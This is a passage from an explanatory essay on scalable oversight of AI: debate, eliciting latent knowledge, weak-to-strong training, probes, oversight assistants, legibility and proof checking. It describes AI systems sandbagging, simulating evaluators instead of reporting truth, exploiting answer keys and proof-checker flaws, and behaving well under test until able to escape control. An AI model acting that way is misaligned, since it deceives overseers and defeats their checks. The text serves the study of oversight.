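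That left 92 comparisons, and they estimated that another researcher would agree with the result 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Because the test is small, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. Fable 5 also did better on the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different research questions, scoring 69 percent. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models shown two proposals for the same question pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they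 or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose a point whenever they failed to see why its choice was better. The researchers' estimated agreement with each other was only 53 percent before they talked, and it rose to 68 percent for the preferences they held with strong confidence afterwards. Scores near chance most likely reflect poor judgement, but the benchmark cannot distinguish poor judgement from good judgement that experts reject.

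Models do much better when they are scored on results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of machine learning experiments and draw conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Across eight research tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4). Designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so the two benchmarks do not show that one is easier for models than the other. But a developer can reward a model directly for experiments that work, while rewarding good judgement of proposals requires relying on raters.

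### Fuzzy parts and correlated evidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that better helpers alone would solve this problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from AISI that Irving co-authored, they consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, and each generation of agents helps people assess whether the next is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own.

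Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, but they make systematic errors on others, including many in research. For example, most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it.

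Splitting a fuzzy task may leave smaller tasks that are just as fuzzy. For example, someone assessing a new AI system has to judge how far the results of an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model apply to the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong judgment can invalidate every conclusion that depends on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

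Correlated evidence can mislead raters even when they judge every part correctly. Suppose ten research papers all conclude that a new system is safe, and that each had a 90 percent chance of reaching this conclusion if the system is safe and a 30 percent chance if it is not. A rater who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent will triple the odds of safety ten times, and put the chance of danger at about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten papers share a mistaken assumption that would have led them to this conclusion either way, the chance of danger is nearly 20 percent.

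A rater who checked only one of these papers could not see how much its evidence overlapped with that of the others. Comparing papers two at a time may not be enough either, because a group of findings can depend on one another even when every pair looks independent. Copies of the same AI model are likely to miss the same errors, and they can write far more papers than people can read. A helper could pick out the few papers that matter most, but the rater would then have to trust that choice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence of this kind.

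They add that some solutions may depend on concepts that people cannot follow at all, so a correct solution might be an unconvincing truth. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments and a better theory, but people may deploy a dangerous AI system based on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

These arguments concern a particularly demanding kind of question, and Bowkis and colleagues did not measure how often raters fail at it. A rater who checks a program or a transit plan with an AI critic may never need to combine evidence from ten correlated papers. The objection is most serious when recursive evaluation is used to decide whether a powerful AI system is safe. To test it, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help on tasks that experts can mark, including tasks with correlated evidence.

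### How long better graders might help

Christiano, who co-invented iterated amplification, expects better graders to help only for the next few generations of models, according to Patel. Those generations could pass quickly. In a November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the technology, and developers could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

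## The view that honesty learned on checkable questions will carry over

Debate and recursive evaluation are meant to bring a rater to the right verdict on every hard question. Some researchers hope to avoid the need for that by training a system to answer honestly where developers can check its answers, and relying on it to stay honest where they can't. People would then accept a surprising answer because they trusted the system's training, much as a driver trusts a fuel gauge. They could accept even a fact that no argument can settle, such as the result of the coin toss that only the advisers saw. But the developers need some reason to think that the system learned honesty, rather than another rule that gives the same answers to every question they checked.

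### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained the difficulty with an imaginary AI that runs a vault full of sensors and machinery to guard a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos they like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the videos look equally good. The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict such a video correctly, so it holds inaccessible information that people badly want.

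The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure what happened, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and tampers in obvious ways. Two very different reporters would get all these cases right. The direct translator finds where the predictor places the diamond and reports that in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and answers with that. It gives the most believable answer, a policy Christiano had described a year earlier.

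| What happens in the vault | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Diamond is there | "There" | "There" |
| The thief carries the diamond past the camera | Diamond is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | Diamond is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief fakes the camera's picture perfectly | Diamond is there | "Gone" | "There" |

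The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, which people would label wrongly. If the training data includes that case, training penalises the translator for answering correctly. Otherwise, both reporters score the same, so the data doesn't favour either.

Anyone can understand that the diamond is gone, so the example does not depend on whether there are ideas humans cannot grasp.

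### What could favour the translator

ARC found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on. To see whether developers could count on this, its researchers played a game in which one side proposed a training method and the other looked for any conceivable case where it would fail.

Under one proposal, a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the result truthfully. A reporter that simulated the watchers would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter could simulate an ideally thorough person who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would match all the labels and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows.

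The developers could also use AI assistance to improve the labellers' understanding. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that debate and amplification work as intended, and still expected the labellers to understand less than the AI. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why, so explanations that people can follow may always lag behind what the predictor has learned.

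Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, because the translator only has to look up where the diamond is, whereas the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. The penalty helps only if translation is simple. If the predictor represents the room as a vast number of atoms, even counting the people in it takes a complicated translation, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

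ARC was more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. It could not rule out that a well-chosen set of hard cases would give the translator a lasting advantage.

Another proposal is to penalise a reporter that works equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a supposed translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese. Someone who "translates" it just as fluently is making things up. ARC replied that a simulator could memorise what the real predictor looks like and produce nonsense when paired with any other.

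These counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but they are weak evidence about what usually happens. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, and admitted that some of its examples were unrealistic. A developer willing to accept a method that would probably work might still combine several of the penalties.

### What correct feedback leaves open

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of ARC's argument into theorems. They consider robustly capable systems, which pursue their goal as well as possible however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator labels 10,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong in the same recognisable way. Honesty no longer earns the highest score, because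 an honest system gets at most 9,900 points and a simulator gets 10,000.

Accurate training labels do not guarantee that a model will be honest on other questions. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict whether programs are correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The labels fit both "the program is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct", but the two differ when a program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. By the theorem, if the evaluator would err anywhere outside the training data, a training method that does not favor one robustly capable system over another may produce the simulator, which predicts the evaluator's judgment rather than the truth.

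The words "may" and "indifferent" limit this result. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem does not establish which of these two is easier to find. Real models also fall short of robust capability, and may never pick up a pattern that affects 1 percent of the labels. The theorem may also understate the problem, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This leaves out ARC's worry about a predictor that represents the world in unfamiliar terms. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often models learn the honest rule.

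### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experiment in which a small model stands in for the human and a large one for an AI that knows more. The small model, the teacher, learns a task from true labels and then labels new examples, making many mistakes. The large model, the student, learns from those labels. The experimenters compare it with an identical model that learned from true labels:

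performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (model trained on true labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the model trained on true labels 80 percent, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that students usually beat their teachers. With a method that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks after learning from a GPT-2-level teacher.

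A student model trained on a teacher's labels can become more accurate than the teacher if the teacher's mistakes have no pattern the student can easily learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows this in a simplified setting. With 75 labelled examples, the student learned every label, including the mistakes, and did about as well as its teacher on new examples. With 2,000, it still learned the mistakes but did better than the teacher on new examples. With even more data, it stopped reproducing most of the mistakes and got nearly every new example right. More data does not bring this benefit when the mistakes follow a simple pattern, as when a reward model learns its raters' errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different mathematical framework, where training on a biased teacher's labels does not converge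 on the truth however many labels there are.

Later work has found limits in practice too. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on true labels, and proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the student becomes confidently wrong in the teacher's blind spots, where a human overseer would be least likely to catch the error.

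In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do the research themselves. The experiments used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to judge which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods used both models' confidence to estimate which of the teacher's labels were likely to be wrong, and corrected those labels.

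Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another of their methods worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's preferences well.

The agents also had help that no overseer of a superhuman system would have. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on the true labels each time. The student never saw those labels, but the agents used the scores to decide which methods to keep. They also looked for shortcuts. They found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and that they could group programs by the model that wrote them and find out which groups had more errors. Without an answer key, a developer could not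 have told the method that recovered 0.97 of the gap from the many that recovered less.

Small models may also be poor substitutes for people. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors were for their student models. Language models have already learned the common misconceptions, so a student is most likely to copy its human teachers on the truths that people predictably reject.

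### Labels that fit together

If human labels cause the problem, developers could try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label thousands of claims as true or false by itself. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels, looking for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, and the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true fits a concept of harmlessness that the model already has, so each of those labels helps the model predict the other.

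They then trained the model on its own labels and compared it with models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
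| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

The blog post task is the most relevant to unconvincing truths because people are bad at it. Five people got only 60 percent of the pairs right. The model performed well below its ability when given their labels as examples, but close to its full ability when given its own.

The method finds only concepts that are already natural to the model. When the experimenters defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. This is hardly a fault, since nobody could have guessed the rule, but it means the method can find truth only if truth is among the model's most natural ways to sort the claims.

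Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that much simpler methods did nearly as well, such as feeding the model's first guesses back to it as examples. They also had trouble reproducing the original algorithm. On the helpfulness task, its label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent, and a developer without true labels would not have known when to stop. The rule against contradictions may have revealed some answers about misconceptions. When they used over ten times as much data on two of the tasks, training on true labels gained about 10 points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing.

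*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why coherent labels are often accurate. The most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description given what the model has already learned, and short descriptions tend to carry over to new cases. But the model learned from human writing, and false beliefs can be coherent too. If someone labelled a hundred probability puzzles as vos Savant's critics would have, a model familiar with their mistake could predict each label from the rest. A human simulator's answers would be coherent in the same way.

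### When something is easier to find than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared prompting methods against probes, which are simple formulas that calculate an answer from the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained one probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would pick up a general signal of truth. Other probes used no labels. Contrast-consistent search, for example, adds "yes" and then "no" to the same question and looks for a signal that takes opposite values in the two cases.

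The experimenters first altered school mathematics problems so that a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points, compared with less than 5 when the experimenters added punctuation and less than 2 when they changed the tense. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct. Nearly every method picked up a real pattern in what the model had learned, but the answers matched each statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

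The probe trained on number comparisons had one clear success, which was telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones in a model with 70 billion parameters. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 87 percent of the time, although it was trained without labelled examples of either. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was right only 67 percent of the time. When at least 99 percent of the commands available for training were safe, as they would be in ordinary use, no other method got above 75 percent.

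Most methods also failed to show when a question had no answer. Given a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, they assigned about the same confidence to both. Combining methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and the models answered without reasoning first, so newer systems might do better.

Probes remain attractive because the impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on a model's behaviour, and probes use more than behaviour. *Trust Functions* cites evidence that a model's internal workings can reflect the correct answer even when its output is wrong. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, study a practical use, in which a lie detector flags suspicious responses while developers collect preference labels.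 But a network that predicts human writing has to keep track of what people believe as well as what is true. A probe fitted to questions on which people's beliefs match the truth could detect either one, so the problem of the two reporters also applies inside the network.

### Overseers trained on experiments

Developers can answer some questions about AI systems themselves without asking a rater. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train one model, the oversight assistant, to answer questions about another. The assistant would learn from the results of a huge number of experiments on the other model, each written as a computer program.

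One of Steinhardt's examples is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. The program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and has the model do each one twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once unlabeled. Another model rates the skill of every response from 0 to 10, and the program records whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. In the training data, this result comes before the description of the tasks, so the assistant learns to work backwards from a large drop to the kind of task that would produce it. Someone who doubts its answer can check it by running the program on those tasks.

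Transluce aims to run about 100,000 programs, drawn from experiments in published papers, on 10,000 different inputs each. That would produce a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, enough to train a model with tens of billions of parameters. Steinhardt concludes that the training data can never be "wrong", even if a program misrepresents the paper it came from, because the assistant learns what happened when the program ran.

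This is true of the program's output but not of how people interpret it. If the model sandbags by adding flaws that the rating model cannot detect, the program will correctly record that the ratings did not drop. Someone still has to decide whether lower ratings are a good test for sandbagging, and this decision may be as fuzzy as the ones that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A reader of *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, another account of Transluce's plans, asked how developers would train overseers once the tasks were no longer easy to verify, giving the example of cheating that can fool expert programmers. It is also easier to check a report that the model sandbags than a report that it doesn't. If the assistant names a situation in which the model sandbags, people can try it, but if it reports that there is none, they can only search for one themselves.

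Even so, the plan would let people check more questions, because they would only have to confirm the faults that the assistant found. Honesty would then have to carry over to uncheckable questions from a far larger and more varied set of checked ones.

### Tests with an answer key

To score any of these methods, experimenters need to know the right answers, which they usually hide from the teacher or the raters, as with the blog posts. A model that beats its raters on such a test is doing more than imitating them. But it might still be predicting what the best-informed people would say, including the experimenters who wrote the answer key. ARC's imaginary reporter did this when it simulated a person who checked for every humanly possible trick.

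Larger tests don't remove this doubt. If a reporter answers 1,000 randomly chosen test questions without error, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.3 percent. That bound doesn't apply to thefts that no human could detect, because the test questions were drawn from a pool that included none of them. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore fail silently. If developers used it to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, they might not learn that it had failed until after a catastrophe.

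Some questions that nobody can check today will become checkable later. Developers could ask a reporter about the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run yet, and score the answer once the experiment is done. This would expose a reporter that repeated what people believed when the question was asked. But a reporter that predicted what people would believe after seeing the results would pass, and it would still report that the diamond was safe after a theft that nobody ever discovered.

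## The view that only explained, proved or tested answers should count

Anyone who relies on a system's trained honesty has to act on some answers that they can neither follow nor check. In the 2018 debate paper, Irving and colleagues remarked that we may not want answers that nobody can explain to us. A rule based on this remark would let people act on an AI system's answer only if they can follow the reasons, a machine can check a proof, or a trial has shown that the answer works. They would leave all other answers unused, even correct ones. In the earlier example with strict raters, they lost 30 truths in every 100 questions this way.

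The main attraction of this rule is that people can apply it without finding out what the system has learned. For example, they can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The rule excludes any useful answer that doesn't meet it, but developers can reduce the number excluded by training systems to give reasons that are easier to check.

### Training for legibility

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to prevent this with a three-role game. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, so they could tell which solutions were correct.

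| Role | Task | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | Write a solution | Correct solutions that the verifier accepts |
| Sneaky prover | Write a solution | Incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts |
| Verifier, a smaller model | Score a solution | Predicting whether the solution is correct |

The developers train the verifier, then train the provers against it, and repeat. Each round gives the verifier new examples of convincing mistakes to learn from. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

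Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The game therefore seems to have raised both c, the approval rate for the truth, and s, the rate for the best falsehood. A developer can release only the helpful prover, but has to trust that it is still being helpful on questions without an answer key.

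The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. Someone who follows the rule may still be better off with the more legible model. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but people can confirm only 50 of those answers, while a more legible model gets 80 right and people can confirm 70. The second model scores lower on a benchmark but gives people 20 more answers they can use.

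*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes part of the legibility tax to training one model to be both correct and checkable. Its method leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged, so that model's accuracy cannot fall. It trains a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions looked more legible, but nobody has measured how much they help people.

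A translated solution may have little to do with how the solver found its answer. This would matter to someone trying to learn what the solver was thinking, but the rule only requires that the reasons given be good. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) take the same view in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They also describe *Self-Proving Models* (2025), which trains a model to prove each answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. With such a verifier, a model that cannot explain itself loses approval for some true answers but gains none for false ones.

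Researchers also disagree about what legibility is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts Kirchner's definition, which depends on how well a weak verifier can reject bad answers, with one based on whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. It warns that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a crucial part that only a stronger model could fill in. A reader who follows every line may not notice the gap.

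Even so, a good explanation can overturn what experts believe. In 2026 the physicist Suvrat Raju collected 50 theoretical physics problems from colleagues' unpublished research, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched nearly 90 percent of the answer key. 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese popular science article, reports that Raju's team gave the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that several of the human solutions were wrong and pointed to the mistakes. After the physicists rechecked, its score rose to 49 out of 50. A rater who trusted the key would have rejected those correct answers. But the answers were calculations, and an expert can usually confirm an error in a calculation once someone points to the faulty line.

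### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof assistant such as Lean can check an argument that no person has the time or patience to follow. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The proof assistant then accepts each step only if a fixed rule of logic allows it, whether or not anyone finds the step plausible. In the Monty Hall debate, a judge could accept every row of the table and still reject the total, but a proof assistant would accept the total because it follows from the rows.

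Length is much less of an obstacle for a machine that checks proofs than for a person. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a version of about 43.1 million lines for the proof checker Lean, which its AI agents had produced in 24 days (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). A person reading a line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 30 years to read it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician and Claude completed in November, has about 17 million lines, and a machine has checked all of them.

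The checking program can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a now-fixed flaw in Lean that let it accept a false statement as proved. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted would have a reason to look for such flaws, so developers should check important proofs with more than one program.

### A refutation that people soon understood

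The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver has to make each of n variables true or false so that a list of conditions holds, each involving three variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving it takes at least 2^(εn) steps, for some fixed ε above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm whose running time has an exponent of order

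n × log log n / √(log n).

As n grows, the factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to consider the hypothesis refuted, although he had not verified the proof. By then Anthropic had also released a proof, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one intended to be simple. Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

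The rule works best in cases like this. The machine check gave experts good reason to believe a surprising result, and within days people had explanations they could study. The answer had been hard to find, but specialists could be convinced of it.

People still had to work out what the theorem implied. Computational Complexity points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is fast in practice. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would not fall below a tenth of n until n passed 2^20,000. The proof is correct, but a reader could still wrongly conclude from it that computers can now solve huge logic puzzles.

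### Whether the theorem is the one people wanted

A machine can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

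The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists raised this problem for much harder mathematics. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its AI-generated proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the informal version was 1,147 pages long.

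Lean had already checked the formal proof, but on November 3 the committee was still comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, according to a statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The comparison showed that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues concluded that the hard question had been whether the theorem proved was the one announced, since a computer can settle whether the proof is valid.

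The committee therefore accepted a proof without having to vouch for each step, but needed weeks of work by leading experts to agree on what the proof established. That kind of work may become the bottleneck as AI systems produce more proofs. The committee held the material back while it checked, which caused much controversy. It then released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

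Yang–Mills theory at least had standard definitions to compare with the formal ones. There is no accepted formal definition of an AI system that does not deceive people. If a developer wrote one and had a machine prove that a system met it, the system might still deceive people in a way the definition left out.

### Trials, and outcomes that arrive too late

A trial can settle a question even when nobody can explain the answer or put the question into formal language. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The children who tested the Monty Hall problem with paper cups did not need to understand it either. If switching made no difference, a player who switched in 200 games would win about 100 of them. The chance of winning at least the 133 expected from vos Savant's answer would be less than 1 in 100,000.

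Trials are much less useful for ruling out rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that a control system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million uses without a failure.

Some results also arrive too late to help with the decision. A government that changes its pension system may wait forty years to see how today's school leavers fare in retirement. Other tests cause irreversible harm. If an AI system would use its first real opportunity to escape its developers' control, testing it with such an opportunity would reveal the danger only once it had escaped.

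Developers can reduce this problem by starting small, as drug companies do when they give a new drug to a few volunteers before thousands of patients. This works if failures at small scale resemble those at large scale. But an AI system that can tell when it has little power, or that it is in a simulation, may behave well until the trial is over.

A trial is also unreliable if its result is measured badly. In ARC's imaginary vault, the fake diamond looks real on camera, so no number of trials that rely on the camera would reveal that it is fake.

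### Checking an answer without seeing inside the system

Someone who cannot check a whole argument may still be able to check randomly chosen parts of it. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is enough for a person to trust an AI system's claim without looking inside the system. The claim must be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review. Each check that counts as evidence must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the system answers. The reviewer must carry out the checks reliably enough. For true claims to pass, the system must also supply the details each check needs.

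Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and h the lowest chance that the reviewer does the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the false claim through, so the chance that it passes is at most

1 − h(1 − q).

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this number after each passed check. If any check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 percent, the reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 20, which is 1/0.05. Zhang and colleagues proved that this limit holds even if the system adapts its lies to the reviewer's questions. The reviewer may follow up suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random.

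They apply this to a claim about the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying the matrices again is slow, so the reviewer can instead pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by the second matrix and then by the first, and compare the result with the claimed product multiplied by the same list. If the claimed product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. For 100-by-100 matrices, each check takes about 30,000 multiplications at most, while the direct method takes a million.

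| Review | Highest chance of accepting a false result | Lowest chance of accepting a true one |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If a method must accept a false result at most 5 percent of the time and a true one at least 90 percent of the time, only the five random checks qualify. But Zhang and colleagues assumed, and did not measure, that the reviewer gets about 99 percent of the random checks right. If the reviewer got only 95 percent right and the system always supplied the needed details, five checks would still keep the chance of accepting a false result to about 4 percent. However, they might reject a true result up to 23 percent of the time, because each added check is another chance to reject it by mistake.

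Their other main example, a conference schedule, shows how quickly the method can become impractical. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A random check finds the conflict 1 percent of the time. If the reviewer does 90 percent of the checks correctly, the score reaches 20 only after 332 passes, far more than the 20 rounds that Zhang and colleagues allow. The reviewer could check all 100 requirements twice in less time. Random checks are most useful when one error shows up in many places, as it does after multiplying by a random list. In most arguments in ordinary language, errors don't spread this way.

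Zhang and colleagues ran simulations rather than testing the method on people. One language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the evidence score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones. A stronger pair of models did better on that exam, accepting 73 percent of correct answers and 37 percent of wrong ones. So asking questions helped only when the questioner could judge the replies, and without checks of known strength, nobody could have known in advance which pair to trust.

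### What the rule leaves out

Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover contested judgements, claims whose evidence is unavailable, or questions about how a program behaves on every possible input. A person who follows the wider rule can still use explanations and tests for some of these, but not for a few of the most important ones.

| Question | Can people follow the reasons? | Can a machine check a proof? | Can a trial settle it in time? |
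|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis false? | Specialists can | Yes | No |
| Does this drug relieve headaches? | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| Will this research project fail? | Often not | No | Yes, at the cost of the project |
| Will this pension reform leave people better off in forty years? | They may disagree | No | No |
| Is this new AI system secretly pursuing its own goals? | Perhaps not | Not without an agreed definition | Perhaps not |

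For the research project, the rule mostly costs money. An AI system may be right that the project will fail, but if it can't explain why, people who follow the rule will run the project anyway. The last question is harder because waiting for a trial could be disastrous. Developers could refuse to deploy any system until someone explains or proves that it is safe. With present methods, that might mean not deploying powerful systems at all, and a company that held back could lose to competitors that deployed theirs.

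The rule also becomes unclear when the unexplained answer is a warning. Suppose a trusted older model reports that a new system is dangerous but cannot give a reason that people accept. If they ignore the report for that reason, they deploy the system. If such warnings are right one time in ten, and a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as a delay, the expected harm from deploying is ten times the harm from delaying.

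A supporter of the rule could answer that deployment also needs a justification, so an unexplained warning only restores the default of waiting. This answer works when waiting is safe, but it gives no guidance when waiting is also dangerous, for example when a model warns of a coming epidemic and recommends an untested vaccine. People could apply a kind of test by checking how often the model's earlier warnings proved correct. But they would have to assume that the new warning resembled the old ones, and a record of predicting ordinary outbreaks is weak evidence that the model is right about a disease no one has seen before.

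## Whether an honest debater can defend every truth it knows

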